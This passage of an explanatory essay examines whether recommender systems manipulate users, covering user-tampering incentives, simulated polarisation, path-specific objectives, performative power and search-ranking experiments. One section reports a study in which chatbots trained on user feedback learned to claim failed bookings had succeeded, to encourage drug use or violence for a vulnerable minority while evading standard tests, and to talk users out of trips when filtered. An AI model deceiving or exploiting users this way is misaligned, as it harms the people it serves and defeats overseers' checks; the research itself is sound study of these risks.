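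That conclusion depends on whether an engagement objective counts as an aim. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) summarises a proposal by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken and colleagues that does not require intentions. They consider a pattern of behaviour manipulative if it tends to influence people by bypassing their rational decision-making, and if this tendency is part of the reason the behaviour exists. The second requirement excludes accidents. For example, seeing a stranger who looks like his former partner might make a recently sober man badly want a drink. The resemblance bypasses his reasoning, but it does not exist because of that effect.

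By this test, the app manipulates people into watching if the angry clips keep them there longer than they would rationally choose and the model shows the clips for that reason. It does not manipulate them into voting no as long as the votes are a by-product. But suppose that people who turn against the railway then watch more clips about it, and that training rewards the model for this later viewing. The app would then show the clips partly because they change people's minds, even though nobody at the company had chosen that as a goal.

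This test is the most useful for a recommender because it replaces a question about a machine's intentions with a question about cause and effect that researchers can investigate. Pepp and colleagues only tentatively favour revising the concept of manipulation. They also consider the view that it hardly matters whether machines literally manipulate people, as long as describing machines this way helps people understand their interactions with them.

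### Advertising and public health

A health ministry that advertises flu vaccination to 40 million people might get 200,000 more of them vaccinated. Like the railway, it contacts many people and expects to change the behaviour of a few. Under Pham and colleagues' definition, whether the campaign is manipulative depends on how the ministry chose its message. A poster explaining the risks of flu reveals reasons to get vaccinated. If the ministry instead tried fifty slogans and kept the one that brought the most people to clinics, without asking whether it gave anyone a reason, the campaign would meet both conditions of the definition. Benn and Lazar could add that vaccination campaigns tend to help people solve a collective problem rather than exploit their failure to solve it.

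Many commercial advertisements would qualify under Pham and colleagues' conditions, since a soft-drink company seldom cares whether its jingle reveals reasons to buy the drink. Benn and Lazar similarly say that if tailoring messages to people's weaknesses is manipulative, it differs little from other advertising, which has always exploited biases.

A definition this broad needs a separate way to judge how serious each case is. Pham and colleagues emphasise damage to trust, which a jingle rarely causes. Concentration of power is another way to tell cases apart. Soft-drink companies compete with each other, and a ministry puts its name on its posters, so the public can argue with them. A large platform decides how prominently each of those messages appears in its users' feeds, and almost nobody outside the platform can see how.

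### Value collapse

White (2024) argues in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* that critics have misidentified the harm. White finds it implausible that platforms control what people do by automatically capturing their attention, as many critics assume, because what people notice depends on their motives and past rewards as well as on how striking a thing is. White also argues that targeted advertising works badly. Drawing largely on the writer Tim Hwang, White reports that about a third of clicks on display advertisements are fraudulent or accidental, and that the share of people who click on banner advertisements has fallen from 44 percent in 1994 to under 1 percent.

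White's alternative comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. In value capture, a person starts with a rich value, encounters a simplified and often numerical version of it, and begins to pursue that version instead. For example, someone who wants to be healthy buys a step counter and ends up caring about steps. Mara might begin posting on LinkedIn to have good conversations about work and come to judge her posts by the number of replies. Value collapse follows when the simple value also narrows her attention. Experiences that could show her what reply counts leave out, such as a long talk with one colleague, no longer seem worth her time. She could still seek them out but has little motivation to.

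White cites an experiment as evidence that values direct attention in this way. Participants learned to associate a colour with winning money, and the colour slowed them down when it later appeared in a different task where it was irrelevant. White admits that this task is quite different from using a social media feed and that the experiment may not distinguish reward from value.

White connects the account to stochastic manipulation through advertising. A population can learn from advertisements that a certain brand of trainers is cool, even if the advertisements rarely sell anything directly. The message is self-fulfilling, because wearing the trainers does make a person look cool once enough people have seen the advertisements. This gives a few large platforms considerable influence over what health, success or attractiveness means to people. On this account, the harm is that a population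 comes to value a narrower range of things, which can happen even if no election is swung and no individual loses control.

This may well describe something important that a count of changed votes would miss. But the figures on weak advertising do not show that feeds have weak effects, since people are exposed to a feed for hours a week and to a banner for a second or two. Value collapse is also harder to measure than a change in votes. Reply counts and watch time are the simplified values that White worries about, so a collapse would look like success in a platform's own data. A narrower range of interests is also not always a loss, as when someone gives up five hobbies for the one they love.

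### What a measurable definition would need

A researcher testing whether the video app manipulated the electorate would need a definition that specifies a population, an outcome and a period, such as the voting intentions of the app's users in the three months before the referendum. The definition would also need a baseline, because a chronological feed might have shown just as many angry clips if angry people post more often. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* likewise asks "relative to what?" of claims about amplified content.

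The definition should state how large a change counts and whether the change is net or gross. In a referendum on a railway, a net shift of 200,000 people against it could consist of 200,000 turning against it, or of 1.2 million turning against it and 1 million turning in favour. The result depends only on the net shift, but someone concerned about autonomy would want to know about all 2.2 million people who changed their minds.

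The size of an effect alone cannot distinguish manipulation from persuasion. One test is whether the system's behaviour depends on the effect. Researchers with access to the app could retrain its model without rewarding it for later viewing by people who had changed their minds, and see whether the angry clips became less prominent. Another approach is to examine how the influence works on people. Susser and Grimaldi suggest asking whether people know that someone is targeting them and why, whether the influence exploits a weakness, how hard it is to resist, and whether people feel used once it is explained to them.

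A researcher would have difficulty putting those questions to the right people. In a random sample of 1,000 users, about five would have switched because of the clips, and neither they nor the researcher could easily tell whether the clips or ordinary reasons had changed their minds about the railway.

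## Why a recommender may learn to change its users

Training would reward the video app for turning people against the railway only if the reward depended on what they watched afterwards. For example, suppose the app shows Mara one of two kinds of content in each round. Content A earns 0.5 clicks per round on average. Content B earns 0.3 in the first round and 0.8 in every later one, because seeing it once changes her.

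A system that maximizes clicks in the next round shows A. Over three rounds, though, A gets 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 clicks and B gets 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.9. A system that maximizes the three-round total therefore shows B, even though B gets fewer clicks in the first round. Training for such totals is called long-horizon optimisation. It usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each round of delay. B still has the higher total if γ is above about 0.46.

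The arithmetic is the same whatever B is. B could be angry clips about the railway, or it could be jazz. If it is jazz, the user finds the first record hard going and then acquires a taste for it, and a good music teacher would choose B too.

A one-round system can also end up showing B. If it tries B once at random, Mara changes anyway, B then earns 0.8, and the system keeps showing B. But it never gives up clicks in order to change her.

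### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to look for incentives to change users. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for the system's choices, utility nodes for its rewards, and structure nodes for other things that matter, such as a user's interests.

An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence something as a means to reward. Tom Everitt and co-authors introduced the term, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate the definition. Leaving out what the system observes before it acts, there is such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*,

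$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_a}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

Here U is the total reward, and U with the subscript is the total reward if X took the value it would have had under some other action a. In the example, X is Mara's taste, and the best policy is to show her B three times, which gets 1.9 clicks. If she saw B but her taste developed as though she had seen A, B would get 0.3 clicks each time, or 0.9 in total. The totals differ, so the system has an instrumental control incentive over her taste.

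A diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path runs from the decision through X to a reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew the diagram for a news feed. In the simplest version, the system sees a record of recent clicks and picks an article, and its reward depends on the next record. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this omits something. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob's friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. So the diagram needs a node for interests that the record doesn't capture, with an arrow from it to later clicks. It also needs an arrow into it from earlier recommendations,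 since what people read can change what interests them. Two kinds of path then lead to reward:

$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{clicks} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{later interests} \to \text{later clicks} \to \text{later reward}$$

Designers want the system to use the first path. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second "user tampering", in which a recommender influences a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system could raise its expected reward this way. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests.

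### Simulated voters

To see whether a standard algorithm would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, each of whom received 30 recommendations of articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. They designed the simulation so that articles from the opposing side made partisan users keener on articles from their own, an effect loosely based on research into social media. The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

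With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent about the first quarter of the session identifying their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they now liked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrist articles to the centrist, whom it could not polarise. The recommender had learned by trial and error to choose B over A.

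However, a crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on tampering even though a harmless policy was nearly as good. The result also suggests that tampering gained few extra clicks, and a learner with noisier data might never discover so small an advantage.

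Nobody wanted those users polarised. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulated an operator who did. In this master's thesis, content close to a user's political belief pulls the belief towards it, while distant content pushes it away. Sparr trained one recommender with a reward for any click, one with a reward only for clicks on far-left or far-right content, and one with a reward only for clicks on centrist or mildly partisan content. The results for 1,000 simulated users, with two untrained recommenders for comparison, were:

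| Recommender | Recommendations clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule | 61% | 20% |
| Reward for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Reward for extreme clicks | 59% | 18% |
| Reward for moderate clicks | 51% | 23% |

Both manipulative recommenders shifted beliefs greatly in the intended direction. The polarising one showed mildly partisan users content they agreed with first and extreme content later, because Sparr's users become easier to influence as they click more. Both did worse than the recommender rewarded for any click, which Sparr sees as a strong argument against deploying them. But polarisation reduced clicks by only one percentage point and increased departures by only three, and somebody who wanted to swing an election might gladly accept that.

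The recommender rewarded for any click generally avoided extreme content, and by the end no far-right users remained. So the same kind of reward led to deliberate polarisation in one simulation but not in the other. The results depend on each simulation's assumptions about how people respond, and neither simulation used data from real users. Barlacchi and colleagues note that simulations in general can explore hypothetical effects, but their assumptions may not hold elsewhere.

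### Long-term pressure without long-term planning

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that the way people select and tune a model can give it an incentive to change its users, even if it predicts only the response to the next item, as many ranking models do. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A news feed can cause one by driving moderate readers away or by changing what the remaining readers click on. Such shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm prevents the collisions it predicts.

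In the clearest test by Krueger and colleagues, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. The programs learned only from the current round's reward, so they were expected to defect, and they almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies learn in parallel and the method periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, cooperation often became dominant. Programs that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the method chose which ones to copy, even though none had planned for later rounds.

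An A/B test can select in the same way. Say a company compares two rankers that both predict only the next click, but one happens to favour A and the other B. After one round, the ranker that favours A leads by 0.5 to 0.3. After three rounds, the ranker that favours B leads by 1.9 to 1.5, and the company adopts it. The length of the test sets the horizon, regardless of what the models predict. The pressure is weaker than in the game, since a company can test only a limited number of rankers for weeks at a time.

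Pressure to improve long-term engagement can work in users' favour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest lowered the ranking of posts that people were likely to open and abandon within a second. In a short test, engagement with the home feed improved, but a longer test showed that users outside Pinterest's core group were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. The engineers changed the threshold for that group, and the revised version also reduced how often people hid or reported posts.

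Retraining can introduce another error into a one-round model. If a ranker can't distinguish a viewer's first showing of B from later ones, and its log contains two later showings for every first one, B's average is 1.9 ÷ 3, or about 0.63 clicks per showing. The model then ranks B above A and shows it to newcomers, who at first click on it only 30 percent of the time. Krueger and colleagues observed a similar error in Q-learning programs that gave no weight to future rewards. Three of five kept cooperating because their past cooperation had usually followed earlier cooperation, which made cooperating appear to bring higher rewards.

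Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed in which each article made readers more interested in its topic. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, and it changed readers' interests faster and by more. Because the simulation was built so that interests would change, the finding concerns only the speed and size of the changes. Among weak models, those with accuracy below 60 percent, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. As a fix, Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each model between copies of the environment so that it could not benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in the game but not in the news feed.

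### Preference amplification

A feed can also intensify people's existing tastes without any incentive to do so. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) models users whose liking for a recommended item grows slightly if it already suits them and shrinks if it doesn't. The recommender estimates these likings and shows high-scoring items more often, so a small initial leaning leads to more recommendations of one kind, which strengthen the leaning and lead to still more. Bhagat and colleagues proved that even with mild drift this process has no fixed point, that is, no state where the user's preferences stop changing. In simulations, the chance of liking an item moved towards 1 or 0, depending on the user's initial leaning. The effect was stronger when recommendations were less random.

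A test on a real video platform lowered the ranking of borderline nudity for users who consistently saw a lot of it. Overall engagement rose by 2 percent, so the ranker had apparently been showing these users so much of it that engagement suffered. That fits a model in which users' tastes change, but it would also happen if their tastes had never changed and the ranker had given their clicks too much weight.

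### Evidence from real users and from chatbots

Pinterest now deliberately rewards engagement with posts unlike any of a user's established interests. Wang and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning and trained ordinary prediction models on behaviour that tends to precede a return to the app. One of their rewards doubles the weight of training examples in which a user engages with such a post. The engineers reasoned that people stay longer if they find new uses for Pinterest. In a live test, the proportion of weekly users active in two or more such uses rose by 0.18 percent. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether these users had acquired new tastes or already had them.

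*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform that had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week in 2022, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once they had received one. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. About 18 percent of the treated users received a reminder, against 2 percent of the others. If the reminders caused the increase, it came from roughly one in six treated users, a surprisingly large effect for a clip of under 30 seconds.

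Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing too little celebrity content to people who would have enjoyed it. Users responded to the reminders, and the system then recommended more content of the same kind. If they are right, the recommender changed its estimates of users' tastes, not the tastes themselves. Still, the experiment shows that a brief exposure can change a real feed for weeks, even when nobody intends it.

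Researchers can test this more directly with chatbots, because they can do the training themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval and disapproval from simulated users played by other language models. The chatbots learned to say that failed bookings had gone through. They also learned to encourage drug use or violence when a user wanted encouragement and rewarded it.

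In the therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2 percent of users rewarded it. It learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. An average over all users could easily miss such a small group. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

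The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues had more success using a second model to filter out harmful conversations, but in the booking task the chatbot then stopped lying and instead talked users out of their trips.

These users were all simulated, and most of the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over up to ten turns did not make the behaviour much worse, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Their experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from feedback to find and exploit a vulnerable minority, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can learn to gradually change what people want.

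It is also unclear how much feedback training contributes to sycophancy in ordinary chatbots. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts conflicting evidence. In one dataset, agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of human approval, which suggests that feedback rewards it. But an earlier study found sycophancy in models that had not yet had such training, though a later check on OpenAI's models did not reproduce this result. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that the preference data used for feedback training were not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers that models learn to imitate. Feedback training can therefore reward flattery without being its main cause.

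### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues propose to remove the incentive through the training objective. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, and a person's political beliefs may be an example. A path-specific objective counts only the reward that an action brings along paths that avoid the delicate part. Ordinary training maximizes the first of these quantities, and theirs maximizes the second:

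$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

Here a is the action being considered, Z is the delicate part, and ā is a default action. The second formula gives the reward the system would earn by taking a if Z developed as it would under ā.

Suppose the designers hold Mara's taste at its starting point. Then B is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 clicks and A is worth 1.5, so the system shows A. If her taste later changes for some other reason, the system can then show her B. Farquhar and colleagues prefer, where possible, to simulate how tastes would develop under a trusted default policy. If Mara would come to like B by the second round under that policy, B is worth 1.9 again. The choice of default can therefore determine what the system recommends.

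Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues. Simulated readers' interests drifted less, predictions were about as accurate, and training time rose by less than 15 percent. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated readers grew to like whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change people does not give the system an incentive to leave them as they are, so it may still change them as a side effect. For instance, the content that interests someone most might also radicalise them. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state "stable" if side effects are unlikely to harm it, and they admit that stability is hard to prove.

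The larger drawback is the lost benefit. In the example, the system gets 1.5 clicks instead of 1.9, and if B is jazz, Mara misses something she would have come to love. The designers also have to estimate how her tastes would have developed under the default, which penalising preference shifts would require too. When there is more than one step, experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effects, so the designers must rely on a simulator or further assumptions.

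### From an incentive to a charge of manipulation

An arrow in a diagram shows that influence is possible, but not whether it would increase total clicks. The diagram would be the same if B received 0.3 clicks in the first round and 0.55 in each of the next two, but B's three-round total would then be 1.4, and a long-horizon system would show A.

Krueger and colleagues point out that even when influencing users raises a recommender's score, other ways of raising it may matter more. Carroll and colleagues add that the incentive to influence users depends on how easily the system can do so, and most of the simulations simply assume how easy it is.

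To show that a deployed recommender exploits user tampering, researchers would have to compare it with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations did not affect users' interests. That requires a simulator accurate enough to stand in for real users. Pinterest's experiments instead compared rankers with and without the new rewards. A positive result from the simulated comparison would establish that the system had learned to change people to get later clicks. It would not distinguish harmful changes from benign ones, such as teaching users about jazz.

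## Measuring how far a platform can steer its users

To show that a recommender has learned to change people, researchers need access to its training and a very good simulator. It is easier to measure how much the platform could change people, whatever its software has learned. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a way to do this, mainly for competition regulators, who struggle to apply the usual tests of market power to online platforms. It defines performative power as the largest average change a firm could cause in its users' data through any action available to it.

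### The definition

In symbols, performative power is

$$P = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} D(f), \qquad D(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z(u), z_f(u))\big]$$

The number of users is n, and u is one of them. ℱ is the set of actions the firm could take at a given moment, such as switching to another ranking model, and f is one of those actions. The user's current data are z(u), for instance the minutes of video that Mara watches in an evening. The potential outcome z_f(u) is what her data would be if the firm took action f. The function d gives the distance between z(u) and z_f(u), which for minutes can be the absolute difference. 𝔼 averages over chance, because Mara might watch the same feed for 20 minutes one evening and 25 the next. Adding up over users and dividing by n gives D(f), the average distance for action f. The supremum, written sup, is the highest value of D(f) that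 any action in ℱ reaches or approaches.

The "users" can also be the people who make the videos. In that case, z(u) might record the length and style of a channel's videos, and P would measure how far a change in ranking could push creators to alter them.

Suppose half of the video app's users watch 20 minutes an evening and half watch 30. A new ranking model would raise the light viewers to 30 minutes and lower the heavy viewers to 20. The average effect is zero because the increases and decreases cancel, but the average distance is 10 minutes because every user's viewing changes by that much. If no other action would produce a larger average distance, the app's performative power is 10 minutes.

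Performative power counts gross changes, because distance has no direction and opposite changes add up instead of cancelling. In the railway referendum, a net shift of 200,000 votes among 40 million users could result from 2.2 million people changing their votes, 1.2 million in one direction and 1 million in the other. If z(u) is 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no, the average effect is 0.005 in size and the average distance is 0.055.

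### What an experiment can recover

Testing one action gives only a lower bound on P. If a new model changes viewing by 10 minutes on average, P is at least 10, but an untested model might change viewing by 15. More tests can raise the lower bound, but a researcher would need a theory of how users respond to everything the firm might do to establish an upper bound.

Even for a single action, the average distance is hard to measure because it depends on each person's outcomes under both models. In a randomised test of the old model against the new one, each group would contain equal numbers of people watching for 20 and 30 minutes. The results would be the same if the new model had affected nobody.

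The test gives a minimum for the average distance, which cannot be smaller than the difference between the two groups' averages. The spread of the data can sometimes raise this minimum. If everyone had started at 25 minutes and half had moved up by 10 and half down by 10, the averages would still agree, but the second group would be split between 15 and 35, which raises the minimum from 0 to 10 minutes. A researcher who used earlier records to sort people into light and heavy viewers before the test would also spot the swap. This works only if the researcher thinks to divide users in the way that matters, so a test that finds no average effect is poor evidence that a platform has little power.

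### Learning and steering

The measure grew out of research on performative prediction, which studies predictions that influence what they predict. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this influence made reliable economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two modern examples. If a video app predicts that someone will like a clip and displays it prominently, the person is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take it and fill it up.

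A firm can therefore make its predictions more accurate in two ways, by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Let R(φ, θ) be the average error of model θ on data that people produce while the firm is using model φ. The performative risk of θ, written PR(θ), is its average error on the data that people produce once θ itself is in use. It splits into two parts:

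$$PR(\theta) = \underbrace{R(\phi, \theta)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{R(\theta, \theta) - R(\phi, \theta)}_{\text{steering}}$$

Suppose again that users watch either 20 or 30 minutes, and that the app cannot tell the two groups apart. Its current model predicts 25 minutes for everyone and is always off by 5. Another model predicts 30 for everyone. On the current data, it is correct for the heavy viewers and off by 10 for the light ones, so its average error is also 5. But if using this model fills the feed with longer videos and everyone starts watching for 30 minutes, its error falls to zero. The learning part of its error is 5 and the steering part is −5. Training on past data would not favor this model, but an A/B test would.

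Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power limits what a firm can gain this way:

$$PR(\theta_{SL}) \leq PR(\theta_{PO}) + 4 L_z P$$

Here θ_SL is the model that fits past data best (SL for supervised learning), and θ_PO is the model with the lowest error after deployment. L_z is the most that the error can change when a user's data change by one unit. Each action leaves users at most P from where they are now, on average, so any two actions leave them at most 2P apart. The proof makes two such comparisons, which gives the factor of 4. In the example, L_z is 1 because the error is in minutes. If the two models are the firm's only options, P is 5, since half of the users would change by 10 minutes. The bound on how much steering can reduce the error is then 20 minutes, and the actual reduction is 5 minutes.

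A firm with almost no performative power can do little better than predict what its users will do, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat. High power means that steering might pay, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the possible gain can be smaller than the limit set by performative power, and a powerful firm may also not know which way to steer. They add that a firm that keeps retraining can settle on a model that fits the data the model itself helps produce, even when another model would do better. They compare this to an echo chamber, because nothing in the data contradicts the model.

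Competition can reduce a firm's power. In a theoretical model by Hardt and colleagues, people alter their data to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. A firm had more power if it could personalise decisions, and less if people had attractive alternatives to its service. When two firms offered perfect substitutes, neither had any power in equilibrium. But social media platforms are far from perfect substitutes, because a person's friends may use only one of them.

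### Lower bounds from display position

Many researchers have already measured how much more often people click on an item when it appears higher on a page. Hardt and colleagues' "discrete display design" turns such results into lower bounds on performative power.

Imagine a page with two slots, where the platform scores items for each viewer and puts the highest-scoring one on top. Let the firm's possible actions be all changes to the scores that are no larger than the biggest gap between any viewer's top two items. One of these actions swaps the top two items for every viewer at once. Let z(u) list the probabilities that viewer u picks each item or nothing, and let the distance be the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities. The causal effect of position, β, is how much the average probability of picking the original top item changes when that item moves to the second slot. Since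 the swap is only one of the available actions, and the top item is only one entry in the list,

$$P \geq \beta$$

This holds only if what one viewer sees does not affect what others pick. Otherwise, an effect measured by changing the page for a few people might not apply when the firm changes it for everyone. The condition is plausible for search advertisements, but less so for a feed of friends' posts.

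Hardt and colleagues applied their measure to a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who used the cut-off in the score that decides which advertisement goes first. The top slot received 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second, so treating each search as a separate viewer gives P ≥ 0.0048. The difference is 21 percent of the second slot's average click rate of 0.02326. Hardt and colleagues consider this a substantial ability to shape clicks, though it amounts to one extra click in about 208 showings. The bound could be twice as high, because a click that the top advertisement loses must go to another advertisement or to none, and the distance counts both changes.

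### The online search experiment

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured position effects directly, without Google's cooperation. The Google Shopping case inspired the study. Google had favoured its own price-comparison service in search results by moving rival services down the page and putting its own in eye-catching boxes. The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for this in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

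The researchers built a browser extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, it hid the page, applied a randomly chosen arrangement and revealed the results, all in about 40 milliseconds. On Google it either left the page unchanged or used one of six alternatives, which swapped results, hid advertisements or Shopping boxes, or did both. Participants who repeated a search saw the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited.

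Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers excluded clicks from each person's first four days, when participants might still have been conscious of taking part, and clicks for which the extension could not reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99 percent of them on Google.

Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 percent. The table shows how many of its clicks the top result lost under each change. The last four rows cover only searches where a Shopping box normally appears, and those searches produced 3.2 percent of the clicks.

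| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Down one place | 44% |
| Down two places | more than 50% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and box added | 44% |
| Down one place, box added | 53% |
| Down one place, advertisements and box added | 66% |

Whichever result was first usually got the most clicks. Relevance mattered too, since Google's own top choice got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there. Moving the top result down two places lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points, so Google's power over clicks on that result is at least 0.27 for these users. The true average distance could be larger, because anyone who clicked on the result only after it moved down would partly cancel out the people who stopped clicking on it.

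Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they could reach personally or by email, so the participants do not represent search users in general. But the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, which makes the result more credible. The Bing figures come from only about 600 searches. The design also assumes that a rearranged page does not affect how people use later ones, so the researchers kept the changes small. An earlier Bing experiment, included in the Commission's case, ended after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse.

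To show how a regulator might use these numbers, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a price-comparison site that gets 80 percent of its referrals from Google, 70 percent of those while it is in the top two results. They take the 66 percent loss for first place and assume that the loss in second place is a fifth smaller. Applying that smaller loss throughout gives

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times (0.8 \times 0.66) \approx 30\%$$

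as the share of the site's traffic that Google could redirect. The 66 percent figure comes from a small and unusual set of searches, however. With the 44 percent loss from a one-place drop, the answer would be about 20 percent.

All of this is power over clicks. Someone who clicks on whichever shoe shop comes first may want exactly the same shoes as before.

### Newer applications

Agarwal and Sen (2026) used similar methods in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* to study the AI-written summaries that Google places on many results pages. Their extension hid the summaries from some of the 1,065 Americans who took part in January and February 2026. Summaries came up in about 42 percent of searches. In those searches, people clicked on ordinary results an average of 0.38 times with the summary and 0.61 times without it. The difference gives a lower bound on Google's performative power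 of 0.23 clicks per search where a summary would appear, or about 0.1 clicks per search overall. Participants found searching just as easy, and the results just as good, without the summaries.

Another group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many dropped out, and some tried to get around the change with other extensions. The people who stay through an unwelcome change may be the easiest to steer, so a study that measures only them can overestimate a platform's power over its original users.

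*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) reports an experiment that hid Amazon's own brands from shoppers on Amazon's site. The shoppers switched to products that were similar in most observable ways, searched no harder, and were no more likely to shop elsewhere. If z(u) is the brand a person buys, the experiment shows that Amazon has considerable power over anyone who would otherwise have bought one of its brands, but it shows much less power if z(u) describes the product itself.

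*Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that chooses whose posts each user sees, when users care about what others do. Showing more of the people most inclined to act raises collective action, and showing more of those least inclined lowers it. If people behave as the model assumes, the most and least collective action the platform can produce therefore come from two extreme networks.

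*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simpler quantity, the "performative response rate", which is the share of people who change their behaviour because of a prediction. Among viewers who swap between 20 and 30 minutes, the rate is 100 percent, as it would be if each had changed by only one minute. Researchers don't have to choose a distance measure to calculate the rate, but they still have to know who changed because of the prediction. This is easier to determine for drivers who leave a suggested route than for people whose tastes have developed over a year.

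### What the measure depends on

Researchers can estimate performative power without a theory of what people really want, and without knowing what the firm intends or what its software maximises. This is a great advantage because people dispute whether a ranking model can have intentions. The estimates also provide the kind of evidence that the moral objection to concentrated power depends on.

But someone has to choose the data, the distance and the actions, and the result can change greatly with each choice. If the video app's possible actions include shutting down, its power over viewing is at least 25 minutes, which is all of the average user's evening viewing. That figure is correct but of little use for understanding steering. A regulator would do better to consider only changes that the firm might plausibly make, which could include changes in what it tells users. *Strategically Deceptive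 Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025), for example, models institutions that mislead people about the algorithm that will decide their case, so that people respond to one model while another determines the outcome.

The average can also hide how the change is spread across users. An action that adds 100 minutes of viewing for 2 percent of users and nothing for the rest has an average distance of 2 minutes, the same as one that adds 2 minutes for everybody. A regulator worried about vulnerable users would have to average over those users alone to calculate the firm's power over them. In *Platform Collective Behavior as Democratic Infrastructure*, Bechmann (2026) objects more broadly that studies of narrow causal effects overlook patterns that people and algorithms produce together across a whole platform.

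Performative power also does not distinguish help from harm. An app that could get people to sleep an hour more would have the same power over sleep as one that could get them to sleep an hour less. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes rating systems separately on how strongly their predictions change behaviour and on how good or bad the consequences are. Hardt and colleagues likewise treat high power as a reason to investigate further, and say that showing harm takes additional argument.

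## Why usage logs cannot separate influence from ordinary changes in taste

The search and shopping experiments measured influence by changing what people saw. Few outsiders can do this for long. Barlacchi and colleagues note that platform restrictions and short observation periods limit experiments on real feedback loops. Researchers can instead study usage logs, which record what a platform showed people and what they did. Logs can cover millions of users over many years, so they may show changes in taste, but the same log can result whether the recommender changed people's tastes or their tastes changed for other reasons.

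### Two worlds with the same log

In January, half of the tracks that Mara plays on a music app are jazz. By December, jazz makes up 70 percent.

In one scenario, the listener's taste never changes. She has always liked piano trios and mostly disliked free jazz, so she plays 60 percent of the trios the app offers her and 20 percent of the free jazz. In January the app offers her equal numbers of each. By December its model has learned her preference, and 90 percent of the jazz it offers her is piano trios.

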